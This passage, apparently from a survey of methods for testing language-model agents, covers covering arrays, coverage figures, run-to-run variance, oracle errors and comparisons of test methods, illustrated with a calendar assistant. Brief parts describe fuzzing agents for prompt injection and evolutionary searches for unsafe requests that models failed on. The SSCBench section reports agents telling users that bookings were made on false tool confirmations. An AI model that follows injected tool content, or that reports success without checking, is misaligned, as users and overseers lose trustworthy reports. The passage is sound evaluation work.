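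| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs missing from rotated images | Rotated pairs missing from upright images | Accuracy, familiar images | Accuracy, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95 | 4 | 7 | 96 | 81 |
| 30° | 75 | 6 | 5 | 76 | 51 |
| 45° | 44 | 9 | 10 | 49 | 18 |
| 60° | 27 | 15 | 7 | 31 | 10 |
| 75° | 20 | 25 | 7 | 24 | 9 |
| 90° | 17 | 28 | 9 | 21 | 9 |

Cody and colleagues emphasise that accuracy falls steadily as the third column rises, and say this refutes the claim that coverage doesn't correlate with error. That conclusion is too strong, because anything that changes steadily with the angle, including the angle itself, would show the same pattern. The fourth column, which measures how much of the test data was new to the network, seems the more natural predictor of error, but it hardly follows accuracy. Also, Li and colleagues had criticised measures of a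 network's internal activity, whereas this experiment measures features of the images.

The last two columns are better evidence because they compare images at the same angle. At 45°, the network recognised 49% of the familiar images and 18% of the unfamiliar ones. A tester with time for only a few hundred images would therefore find more errors by choosing unfamiliar ones. However, the comparison doesn't hold the digit fixed, so some of the gap may arise because certain digits are both harder to recognise after rotation and more likely to form new pairs.

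The choice of factors also mattered a lot. Without the region, the researchers found no correlation between coverage and error, because loops and ink barely change when an image rotates. They had added the region because they needed a factor that depends on rotation. A team that doesn't know what will make its system fail can't choose factors this way.

Coverage also ignores how often each combination appears. That is reasonable when testing ordinary software, because one appearance is enough to expose a deterministic fault. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains that training data is different because a model learns from repetition. If 10,000 training requests include every pair of values from the calendar factors, pairwise coverage is 100% even if only one request combines Spanish with 50 tools, and the model may have learned little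 from that one request.

A pilot study with one public dataset and several classical learning algorithms measured how often each combination occurs and how uneven the frequencies are. Uneven data sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Adding more data didn't always remove the effect, and standard methods for ranking feature importance didn't predict it. A simple rule such as "balance every pair" would therefore be premature.

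### Combination coverage in test suites

*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* provides the largest body of evidence on combination coverage in software tests. It covers 295,624 test suites for 32 scenarios from eight open-source projects, and examines how well a range of measures that don't need the source code correlate with a suite's ability to detect faults. The study concludes that *value combination coverage*, which is based on the combinations of levels a suite contains, is a valid predictor. Measures of how the tests are distributed generally took less computation.

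This is encouraging evidence for covering arrays, at least in conventional software. How strongly it supports coverage itself depends on whether the compared suites had the same number of tests, for the reason the random calendar rows illustrate. The paper also warns that a suite's properties can substantially affect how well a measure works, so a team shouldn't expect one threshold, such as 90% of pairs, to mean the same thing for every system.

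The result also assumes a fixed list of factors. If the calendar team adds attendees' names as a factor, coverage of its existing suite will probably fall, even though the tests are as good at finding failures as before.

### Five coverage figures for agents

*AgentAssay* offers the most detailed set of coverage figures for agents. The last column of the table applies them to an invented test suite for a version of the calendar assistant that has ten tools:

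| Figure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | tools that the tests called ÷ tools available | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| Path | distinct sequences of actions and tools ÷ estimated total | 12 of 18, or 67% |
| State | classes of state reached, scored against the number expected with the exponential formula given earlier | 50 reached and 50 expected, or 63% |
| Boundary | parameter limits that some call reached or came close to ÷ all limits | 3 of 4, or 75% |
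| Model | language models tested ÷ models the agent should support | 1 of 2, or 50% |

The overall figure is the geometric mean of the five (the fifth root of their product), which here is 62%. A geometric mean penalises gaps, so an agent whose tests call no tools scores zero overall, however good the other figures are.

The separate figures are useful as a checklist, since a team that learns its tests never called four of the ten tools knows what to test next. The overall figure is harder to defend. Running the same requests on the second model raises model coverage to 100% and the overall figure to at least 72%, but the team could also reach 72% by deciding not to support the second model, without running another test. The paper also acknowledges that tool coverage counts only whether a tool ran, so one trivial call counts as much as a hundred varied ones.

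The link between the five coverage figures in *AgentAssay* and the failures found is still a hypothesis. *AgentAssay* states as a proposition that a suite with higher coverage on all five should find at least as many distinct faults on average, under "mild regularity conditions". It offers an analogy with code coverage and says that an experiment confirms the claim. But that experiment, with 5,250 runs on five models, reports tokens, costs, response times and whether the software recorded each run properly, not the number of faults. In a later experiment, the agents passed every test, so there were no failures for coverage to predict. The paper says that experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation.

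A team could test the hypothesis on its own agent with fairly little effort by recording and judging 2,000 runs, then drawing thousands of suites of 50 runs each from that pool. Because the suites are all the same size, the team could check whether those with higher coverage contain more distinct failures.

Differences in conversation length could still distort the comparison, because long conversations reach more states and probably fail more often. The suites should therefore contain the same mix of lengths. A failure can also raise coverage itself. If the assistant calls `book_room` when the user asked only for a meeting, that mistake may create a sequence no other run has produced, and path coverage would then rise because of the failure. The team can avoid this by running each request twice, calculating coverage from the first run and counting failures only in the second.

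Comparisons of this kind test whether coverage indicates how good a finished test suite is, not whether it helps a search find failures. For agents, there is better evidence that coverage helps a search. With the same number of runs, for example, VeriGrey provoked more unwanted actions with its record of tool sequences than without it.

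## Reading results when the same input can pass and fail

In coverage figures, a pair of levels counts as tested after one run. But a language model may give a different result on the next run, and the oracle may wrongly pass or fail either run.

### How much results vary between runs

A *flaky* test passes on one run and fails on another even though the program hasn't changed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares agents' behaviour to this problem, but for agents, flaky tests can be the norm. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, ran 32 coding scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

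Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't stop the same input from passing on one run and failing on another. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs of coding agents. Each configuration attempted the same 500 software tasks ten times, which gave it ten scores. The best and worst of those scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the spread was no smaller at temperature 0. Rounding and the way a server groups requests can still change a word, and later words depend on it. In one case, two runs at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". Their first tool calls differed, and only the second run fixed the bug.

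An average pass rate doesn't show how consistently an agent solves the same task. One of the agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on a typical attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. The last figure matters most for a calendar assistant, because users expect it to work every time.

Single tool calls are steadier. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 150 tool-calling tasks ten times each at temperature 0 on two Llama models and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and only 0.7% to 2.7% of the tasks switched between pass and fail. They also report that harmless changes to the prompt had an effect 11 to 58 times as large as rerunning it. That ratio is misleading because it compares the spread of individual results after rewording with the spread of average scores after rerunning, and averages vary less. A rough estimate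 from their figures is that rewording changed about 20 times as many individual results as rerunning did for the smaller Llama, three times as many for Gemini, and about the same number for the larger Llama.

### The chance of seeing a failure

Suppose the assistant fails in 10% of runs when a Spanish request is missing a detail. This is the failure probability, *p*. One run passes with probability 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, λ runs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^λ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

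1 − (1 − *p*)^λ

Here λ is the index of the array, the number of times each combination appears. The nine-test array contains each pair once, so it finds this failure 10% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding it, (0.9)^λ must be at most 0.05, so each pair must appear at least 29 times. The team would have to run the array 29 times, for a total of 261 test runs.

| Failure probability | Chance of seeing it in 5 appearances | Appearances needed for 95% | Runs of the nine-test array |
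|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 | 45 |
| 30% | 83% | 9 | 81 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 | 261 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 | 531 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 | 2,691 |

The table also shows that an input can pass many times in a row and still sometimes fail. After 29 straight passes, the tester can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 10%, but if the rate were 5%, all 29 runs would still pass 23% of the time.

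The formula assumes that every prompt for the pair has the same *p*. Suppose half of the possible prompts fail 20% of the time and the other half never fail, which still averages 10%. If the tester writes one prompt and runs it 29 times, the chance of seeing a failure is only about 50%, because the prompt may be one that never fails. If the tester runs 29 different prompts once each, the chance is 95% again.

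Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate these two sources of variation. If the tester runs each of *M* prompts *N* times, the variance of the average result is

(τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)] / *N*) / *M*

where ρ is a prompt's own rate of success or failure, τ² is the variance of ρ between prompts, and E stands for the average over prompts. More runs of each prompt shrink only the second term, while more prompts shrink both. In the example, 30 runs of one prompt estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 11 points, and single runs of 30 prompts reduce this to 5.5. Running ten prompts three times each gives 6.1, which is nearly as good, and also shows which prompts are flaky. None of this helps if the prompts don't resemble what users write.

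### Telling an effect from chance

If the assistant fails more often in Spanish than in English, the tester needs to know how large a difference chance alone would produce. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) gives an example from a system that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. The researchers removed one component at a time and reran the system on 624 patients. These components run after the ranking, so removing them couldn't affect it. The score still moved by up to 2.4 points, because each rerun called the model again at a temperature of 0.3. Someone who didn't know this might have concluded that one of the components was harmful.

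Repeated runs of the same prompt measure this kind of noise, but they miss the effect of rewording, and changing a factor also changes the wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. Together these rates show no clear sign of gender bias, though the first alone would suggest it. For their main tests, they used paraphrases that changed about as many words as the edit under study. The method can still detect real effects, since they used it to find clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

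The calendar team could likewise compare the gap between English and Spanish results with the gap between results for two sets of English wordings. This baseline is imperfect because a paraphrase changes the input less than a translation does.

When every request has an English and a Spanish version, *McNemar's test* uses the pairs in which the results differ. Suppose that, of 100 requests, 12 fail only in Spanish and three fail only in English. If language made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) uses this test to compare two modes of program-repair agents. The paper notes that the test treats each result as fixed and so doesn't measure how much a rerun would differ. The researchers therefore repeated many of their runs.

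A result of 3.5% is below the usual threshold of 5%, but the team may be making many comparisons. If it tests all 54 pairs of levels at that threshold, it should expect two or three false alarms even if no pair matters. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.09% for 54 pairs, so the Spanish result is no longer significant. When Yang and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study that reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style, only five of 120 tests were significant. Without a correction, about six would be significant by chance at the 5% threshold.

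Correcting for 54 comparisons more than doubles the runs the team needs at each level, from about 200 to about 440, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 20%. The team could instead use the array to pick a few suspicious pairs, then test only those with new runs.

A team may only want to know whether the assistant is good enough. *AgentAssay* proposes three verdicts based on the *Wilson interval*, a range of plausible values for the true pass rate:

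(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p̂* is the observed pass rate, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The assistant passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. If the assistant must pass 85% of the time and passes 27 of 30 runs, the interval runs from 74% to 97%, so the result is inconclusive. This may frustrate a team that wants to release, but 27 passes in 30 runs are not enough evidence that the assistant meets the required rate. With the same 90% pass rate over 200 runs, it would pass.

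### Stopping early

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a number of runs chosen in advance. A tester who checks the interval after every run, and stops as soon as it supports the desired verdict, has many chances to be misled by a lucky streak. The paper instead uses *confidence sequences*, which are wider intervals designed to hold at every step at once.

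A *sequential probability ratio test* is simpler when the tester can name an acceptable and an unacceptable failure rate, say 5% and 15%. The tester starts with a ratio of 1, multiplies it by 0.15/0.05 = 3 after each failure, and multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, about 0.89, after each pass. The test ends when the ratio reaches 20, which favours the higher rate, or falls to 1/20, which favours the lower one. Three failures in the first five runs end the test, as do 27 passes in a row at the start. A fixed test with similar error rates needs 90 to 100 runs, and the sequential test takes about half as many on average.

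This ratio is an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence. *CELEUS* (2026) uses a general rule for e-processes. If the tester rejects a hypothesis only when the e-process reaches 1/α, the chance of ever rejecting a true hypothesis is at most α, however often the tester looks. The upper limit here is 20 because α is 5%.

### Five kinds of oracle and their errors

All these calculations take the verdict on each run as given. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, explains why that is optimistic for language models. Many requests have several good answers, and people may disagree about which answers are correct. Testers can choose from five main kinds of oracle, which suit different channels of the input interface:

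| Oracle | Channel it suits | Example for the calendar assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Schema check | model to tool | the duration is a whole number from 15 to 480 |
| Known answer | model to tool | one call to `create_event`, for Thursday at three |
| Relation between two inputs | user to model | English and Spanish versions produce the same event |
| Final state | model to tool, over several calls | the calendar holds one new event with Ana |
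| Model as judge | tool to model | the reply admits that the tool reported an error |

Schema checks rarely raise false alarms, but they miss any wrong value that has the right type. In the tool-calling audit, malformed output made up 30% of the smaller Llama model's failures, 7% of the larger one's and less than 1% of Gemini's. As models improve, schema checks catch a smaller share of their failures.

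Comparing the output with a known answer catches a wrong day as well as a missing field. But if the answer key is too narrow, the comparison rejects acceptable outputs, such as the title "Ana call" when the key lists only "Call with Ana". The tester also has to write an answer for every request, which limits how many requests the team can test.

Relations avoid that work, because one rule can check any number of pairs. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes a tool by Cho and colleagues, reports that 0% to 70% of the failures they checked by hand were false alarms, depending on the relation and the task. The tool also misses failures. It uses a similarity score to decide whether two free-text answers mean the same thing, and Cho and colleagues set the score's thresholds to keep 75% of the true failures in a preliminary sample. Relations of this kind also can't detect an error that is the same in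 both outputs, such as when the assistant books the same wrong day in both languages.

Checking the final state works well when the task is to change something. The result doesn't depend on how the assistant got there, so any sensible sequence of calls passes, but so does a run in which the assistant deleted an event by mistake and then restored it. The check also doesn't cover the reply, so a run can pass with a correct calendar even if the assistant's message tells Ana's colleague the wrong time.

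A model acting as a judge can read that message. Kohl and colleagues note that reliable judges are hard to build, and that automated judgements are often scores, so someone has to choose the threshold for a pass.

He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, compared several automated oracles with human reviewers. They planted errors in tool results, such as a wrong return date for a flight, and asked whether the agent had relied on the error. The table covers 120 runs with a planted error and 40 without. The state rules closely resemble final-state checks. A program derived the rules from correct databases and flags anything that breaks them.

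| Oracle | Cases of reliance it found | Alarms that were correct | False alarms: error planted, agent didn't rely on it | False alarms: no error planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema check | 0% | no alarms | 0 of 32 | 0 of 40 |
| State rules | 84% | 72% | 29 of 32 | 0 of 40 |
| Model as judge | 56% | 75% | 15 of 22 | 3 of 39 |
| Judge with details of the planted error | 83% | 81% | 16 of 20 | 5 of 32 |

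The judges' totals are lower because they sometimes gave no verdict. The schema check found nothing because the planted errors were all well-formed. The middle column shows that the state rules mostly detected the planted error itself, whether or not the agent had relied on it, so comparing only the first and last columns makes them look more accurate than they were. The judges had the same weakness to a lesser degree. He et al.'s own automatic labels, which used the known correct and planted values, did better and agreed with the reviewers on reliance in 111 of the 120 runs.

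These rates apply to one difficult question and may not carry over to simpler ones, but they show how an oracle's errors make testing harder. If a judge notices 56% of failures, a failure with *p* = 0.1 is reported in only 5.6% of runs, and a 95% chance of seeing it takes 52 runs instead of 29. Conversely, an oracle that wrongly fails 5% of good runs has a 77% chance of reporting at least one failure in 29 runs of a perfect assistant.

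### When a planted error is a fair test

Planting an error in a tool result is a useful way to test the channel from tool to model, but the results are easy to misread. Suppose `create_event` reports success without saving the event, and the assistant tells the user that the meeting is booked. The tester can fairly conclude that the assistant ignores evidence against a tool's report only if it had seen such evidence, for instance by checking the calendar again before it replied.

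He and colleagues turn this into a two-part rule. Before a case enters the benchmark, they must find at least one permitted sequence of steps in which contrary evidence reaches the agent before it first uses the false information. Then, for each run, they record whether the evidence arrived before the first use, after it, or never. The evidence must also be sufficient to refute the false information. For example, a list of a shop's product options doesn't refute a wrong option in an order until the agent knows which product the order refers to.

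They tested five agent configurations on shopping and airline tasks, in 1,191 runs with planted errors. One type of error was much like the calendar example: the airline's tool confirmed a change to a reservation but didn't make it. Adding up the results by agent gives this picture for the main set of 141 runs:

| When contrary evidence arrived | Runs | Runs in which the agent relied on the false confirmation |
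|---|---|---|
| Before the first use | 57 | 17 |
| After the first use | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs (72%), but in only 30% of the runs in which they had already seen contrary evidence. The models that differed most were GPT-5.6 Luna, which saw the unchanged reservation first in all 29 of its runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which never looked in any of its 30. DeepSeek relied on the false confirmation every time, but because it never saw evidence against the tool, this doesn't show how it treats such evidence. The lower rate among agents that had seen contrary evidence also doesn't prove that seeing it prevented mistakes, because agents that check may differ in other ways.

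Some planted errors appear alongside the evidence that contradicts them. When the researchers moved a return flight to a date before the outbound one, the same tool result showed both dates, yet agents relied on the wrong date in all 149 runs. This is much stronger evidence of a failure to notice contradictions than the 72% figure.

Runs without contrary evidence may still reveal a different problem. If the team requires the assistant to check the calendar after every booking, an assistant that never checks fails. Without that requirement, it is less clear that skipping the check is a failure, because according to the airline tool's description, a success message means the change has been saved. The team has to decide which behaviour it is testing before it counts the failures.

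Running each case once can't settle the matter either, because the timing of the evidence changed category in 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs with the same case and agent. In a separate comparison, removing a cue to read the reservation again reduced the number of runs with timely evidence from 54 of 115 to none. For a claim about ignored evidence, λ should therefore count only the runs in which the evidence came first. At the airline experiment's rate of 57 in 141 runs, a tester who needs 29 such runs should plan for about 72 in total.

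## What each method buys for the same number of runs

Random choice is the baseline for comparing methods at an equal number of runs, and it takes almost no preparation. For the calendar assistant, the tester can build each test by picking one of the three levels at random for each of the four factors.

Nine randomly generated tests have a 65% chance of containing a given pair of levels, since each test misses the pair with probability 8/9 and (8/9)⁹ is about 0.35. The nine-test covering array always contains the pair, so it is clearly better if the pair causes a failure every time.

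That advantage nearly disappears when the pair causes a failure in only 10% of runs. Running the array 29 times takes 261 runs and finds the failure 95.3% of the time. With random rows, each run has a 1/9 × 1/10 = 1/90 chance of showing the failure, so 261 runs find it with probability 1 − (89/90)²⁶¹, or 94.6%. Random rows also contain each pair 29 times on average. One pair may appear 24 times and another 34, but this unevenness makes little difference because each appearance has only a 10% chance of causing the failure.

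Repeating the same array tests only 9 of the 81 combinations, while 261 random rows include about 78. If the assistant fails only on Spanish requests with a missing detail and 50 tools, repeating the array will never reveal the failure.

Relabelling the levels at each repeat solves this. If the tester swaps "missing a detail" and "contradictory" throughout, the table still contains every pair once, but test 6 becomes a Spanish request with a missing detail, one turn and 50 tools. A systematic version uses the rows (*a*, *b*, *a* + *b* + *c*, *a* + 2*b* + *d*), again taking remainders after division by 3, and changes *c* and *d* between repeats. The nine choices of *c* and *d* give nine arrays that share no rows and together contain all 81 combinations.

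The table gives the chance of finding a failure that depends on one pair or one triple of levels:

| Tests | Pair, fails every time, 9 runs | Triple, fails every time, 9 runs | Pair, fails 10% of the time, 261 runs | Triple, fails 10% of the time, 261 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same array repeated | 100% | 33% | 95.3% | 32% |
| Array relabelled at random each time | 100% | 33% | 95.3% | 63% |
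| Random rows | 65% | 29% | 94.6% | 62% |

The figures for triples are averages. With the same array repeated, 36 of the 108 triples have a 95.3% chance and the other 72 have none. Relabelling takes a few lines of code, so a team that plans to repeat an array has little reason not to do it.

### When random choice catches up

Random choice can also do nearly as well as covering arrays when failures are fully repeatable. Arcuri and Briand (2012) proved in *Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing* that, when any combination of configurable features is allowed, random testing becomes more effective as the number of features grows and approaches the effectiveness of covering arrays.

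This happens because an array needs more tests as the tester adds factors, but a random test's chance of containing a given pair stays the same. For on-off factors, the smallest pairwise array has 6 tests for 10 factors, 10 for 126 and 14 for 1,000. Random test sets of those sizes contain a given pair 82%, 94% and 98% of the time. Building an array for hundreds or thousands of features also takes a lot of computation, so Arcuri and Briand conclude that random testing may do better on large systems.

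They also point out that when the team can't run a whole array, random tests still provide a minimum chance of detecting a fault, however many features it involves. An array cut short loses its guarantee, but it isn't necessarily worse than random testing. Five tests taken at random from the calendar array contain a given pair 56% of the time, compared with 45% for five randomly generated tests.

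Arcuri and Briand found that forbidden combinations can reverse the result, making random testing arbitrarily worse than covering arrays. Suppose a calendar application has an offline mode that works only when ten other on-off settings are all off. Only one of the 1,025 valid configurations has offline mode on. A tester who picks uniformly at random among them needs 1,025 tests on average to reach it, whereas any array that covers the valid pairs must include it. Each further setting that has to be off roughly doubles the gap between the two methods.

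An experiment on conventional software gave mixed results. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial and Random Testing Effectiveness for a Grid Computer Simulator*, looked for configurations that made a simulated computer network deadlock, meaning that it stopped because its parts were waiting for each other. The simulator had 14 settings with two to five values each. They ran each test suite at five simulation lengths and compared each array with the average of eight random suites of the same size:

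| Strength of array | Tests | Deadlocks found by array | Average found by random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 0 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| 3 | 161 | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 752 | 14 | 10.1 to 13.3 |

The four-way array did better than random tests, but the pairwise array did worse, perhaps because the random tests happened to cover more combinations of four and five settings. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that an array larger than the smallest possible one might therefore find more faults. However, the study used only one array of each strength, and running it at five simulation lengths doesn't make it five independent arrays, so the differences are less certain than the reported significance tests imply.

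The same paper helps explain why earlier comparisons disagreed. Studies that found little or no benefit from arrays had mostly used two-valued factors. When every factor has two values, a random suite with as many tests as an array covers 94% to 99% of the combinations. With ten factors of ten values each, it covers only 82% of the pairs. Random testing needs three to four times as many tests as an array, on average, to cover every combination, because the last gaps take a long time to fill.

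### Boundaries and feedback against random choice

Boundary tests have the clearest advantage over random tests when a mistake affects a single value. If a programmer mistypes the calendar tool's 480-minute limit as 481, one direct call with 481 minutes exposes the mistake, but 261 calls with random whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 have only a 23% chance of finding it. If the programmer typed 500 instead, the random calls would have a 99.5% chance. Direct calls to a tool take so little compute that random testing can find larger mistakes just by making many of them.

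For fuzzing, the fairest comparison keeps everything the same except the coverage signal. VeriGrey did this in an ablation and found a gain of about 11 percentage points with GPT-4.1, but only for prompt injection. The ablation doesn't show how the fuzzer would compare with a covering array.

The ranking may also depend on how long testing continues. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) describes a fuzzer for agents that store memories between sessions. Changing only the user's question found failures faster at first, because each test could reuse a saved memory, but progress slowed as the variations ran out. Changing the memory was slower at first, because the fuzzer had to build and check a new memory for every test, but it kept finding failures that the first approach couldn't reach. A team that compared the two after a short run could easily choose the wrong one for a long run.

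### Comparisons on language models

No published experiment appears to compare covering arrays, boundary tests, coverage-guided fuzzing and random sampling on the same language model or agent with the same number of runs. The closest, *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), leaves out fuzzing. *M3-Test* asked four models questions about pictures, combining five kinds of image edit, such as blur, with five kinds of text edit, such as typing errors. Each edit had four strengths, so every question had 5 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 400 combined versions.

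They ran all 400 versions, which let them work out afterwards what any smaller selection would have found. The comparison includes only questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and after every single edit. The table shows the percentage of vulnerable questions, those that failed in at least one combined version, that each method found with 25 runs per question:

| Order of tests | BLIP-2 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
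|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46 | 40 | 43 | 44 |
| Pairwise covering array (average of 64) | 51 | 55 | 53 | 57 |
| Strongest edits first | 61 | 68 | 65 | 68 |
| Combinations that failed most on the other models first | 66 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

Testing the strongest edits first found more failures than even the best of the 64 covering arrays on every model. Both methods try roughly every pairing of an image edit with a text edit, so they differ mainly in how strong the edits are. A covering array must use many of its runs on mild edits, which rarely cause failures. The result favours testing at extremes, although the strongest edit in a tester's list is not quite a boundary, because behaviour need not change there.

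The arrays' lead over random choice is less clear. About 42% of the versions duplicated another version of the same question, often because a mild text edit had changed nothing. When a row of an array was a duplicate, the researchers replaced it with one from the list of strongest edits. Because choosing the strongest edits outperformed the arrays, these replacements may account for some of the arrays' success.

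Testing only the extremes also missed failures. Of the questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL failed on some other combination. Using past failures to order the tests did best, but collecting the records from the other models would take 327,000 to 420,000 calls, so this method makes sense mainly for a team that already has records from testing earlier models.

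A comparison on chat assistants gives arrays less support. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with unsafe requests and also tested two in-car assistants that recommend places to visit. It described each request by 8 or 13 factors, such as slang, politeness and type of venue, and used a language model to write the text. Each method got two hours for the safety tests and three hours for the car assistants.

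In the safety tests, arrays covering four-way combinations found about as many failures as random choice. ASTRAL, an existing method based on a table of feature combinations, beat them on only two of the six models. An *evolutionary search*, which repeatedly mixes and changes the most promising rows, did best. On average, its share of failing requests in the safety tests was about 2.2 times that of the best alternative. Like a coverage-guided fuzzer, it uses the results of earlier runs to choose what to try next, but it relies on a judge model's score of how bad each reply is instead of coverage.

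GPT-4o-mini both guided the search and judged which replies were failures, so the search could favour requests that the model misjudged. The search also found less variety on weaker models. When the researchers grouped similar failures from the safety tests, the search reached 79% to 86% of the groups on four of the six models, compared with 88% to 92% for random choice and four-way arrays. The search might suit a team that wants many examples of failure, but random rows may work as well for learning what kinds of failure exist.

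### Finding failures and estimating how often users meet them

These comparisons measure how many failures each method finds. A team may also want to know how often users will encounter a failure, and a method that is good for one purpose can be poor for the other. Picking rows at random from the input model is different from sampling real requests, where some combinations are far more common than others.

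Suppose 1% of real requests to the calendar assistant are in Spanish with a missing detail, and the assistant fails on 30% of these and 2% of all others. Users see a failure in 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.3% of requests. In the nine-test array, one test in nine is a Spanish request with a missing detail, so the average failure rate is (30 + 8 × 2)/9 = 5.1%, more than twice the rate users see. If the assistant failed mostly on common requests, the array would underestimate the rate users see.

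The array is much better at finding the problem. Running it 29 times tests the bad combination 29 times and is almost certain to show a failure. A random sample of 261 real requests contains the combination two or three times on average and has a 54% chance of showing a failure from it.

Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, tested a system that detects objects in photographs. They sorted images by whether they contained people, vehicles, outdoor objects and accessories, then chose sets that covered every two-, three- or four-way combination of these features. Results on these sets didn't reproduce the quality figures the system's developer gave. As the number of features combined increased, the sets also became less like the developer's data, because covering combinations gives rare ones about as much weight as common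 ones.

The paper concludes that such sets will "never" reproduce the developer's figures. This is too strong, because the tester can weight the results. If φᵢ is the share of real requests that belong to row *i* and μᵢ is the failure rate there, the overall failure rate is the sum of φᵢμᵢ over all the rows. But nine tests measure only nine of the 81 rows, and the team also needs to know each row's share of requests.

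A second experiment suggests that approximate shares may be enough. The researchers tested a network that labels features of pedestrians, whose developer reported an accuracy of about 95.5%. Choosing images evenly across the features gave a clearly different accuracy. Choosing them according to how common each feature was gave a result much closer to the developer's figure, even when the researchers estimated the frequencies themselves. Including links between features, such as age and height, improved the match further. However, the test images came from the training data, so the match doesn't show that either figure describes performance on a real street.

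Estimating a rate precisely also takes many more runs than finding a failure. Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate that checking a claimed failure rate of 5% to within half a percentage point takes at least 9,326 tests, even when allowing a 20% risk of each kind of wrong conclusion.

The two aims also divide a fixed number of runs differently. *Neyman allocation*, a standard method for estimating an average across groups, gives each group runs in proportion to φᵢ√(μᵢ(1 − μᵢ)). (The paper prints the formula without the square root.) In the example, Spanish requests with a missing detail would get about 8 of 261 runs, compared with 29 in the repeated array. A team with both aims should therefore keep two sets of results and report a failure rate only from the set that reflects real use.

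### What each method needs, guarantees and misses

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering array | an input model, but no code or model internals | every listed combination of *t* levels appears | unlisted factors and many larger combinations |
| Boundary tests | stated limits, or a measure of distance to search for them | a test on each side of every listed limit | failures away from those limits |
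| Coverage-guided fuzzing | seeds, an automatic oracle and a signal | nothing in advance | failures whose path produces no new signal |
| Random rows | an input model | a known chance of including any listed combination, if none are forbidden | some combinations, by bad luck |
| Random real requests | a record of real use | an estimated failure rate with a known margin of error | rare requests, most of the time |

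The guarantees cover what the tests contain, not which faults they find. A fuzzer guided by neuron coverage needs access to the model's internals, one guided by edge coverage needs the tool's code, and one guided by sequences of tool calls needs only a log.

### Combining the methods

The methods miss different failures, so a team can often use one to catch what another misses. A simple way to combine them is to use boundary values as levels in a covering array. The calendar team could add the requested duration as a fifth factor, with levels of 15, 30 and 480 minutes. The smallest pairwise array would then have 11 tests instead of nine. The *M3-Test* results are a reason to include extreme levels, such as 50 tools, even if most users have fewer.

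A covering array can also supply seeds for a fuzzer. The nine calendar tests cover all three languages and every pair of levels, and the fuzzer can then change their wording in ways the input model doesn't cover. If the fuzzer started from nine complete English requests, most of its runs might use inputs close to them. A fair test of this idea would run the same fuzzer from nine array seeds in one set of campaigns and nine random seeds in another, with equal numbers of runs.

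Covering arrays can also be applied to features that a network has learned. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method that divides a *latent space*, a compressed numerical description of the inputs, into regions that each hold about the same amount of data. The method uses a covering array to choose combinations of regions and generates inputs from them. This reduces the need to name factors, but failures may be hard to describe in words.

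Testers can also turn failures into new factors. If the fuzzer finds that the assistant can't book a call with someone named O'Brien, the tester can add a factor for names with three levels: plain, with an apostrophe and with an accent. Including duration, there are now six factors, and 12 tests can cover all their pairs. The new array can show whether apostrophes always cause trouble or only do so in combination with something else, such as Japanese requests.

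Testers can also get factors from recorded traffic. SBA Research's *Manuel Leithner at ICTSS 2025* reports work on inferring parameters and their values from network traces when testers don't know the format. A calendar team could probably do something similar with its logs of tool calls, which already contain named arguments. Someone would still need to decide what varies in the users' messages.

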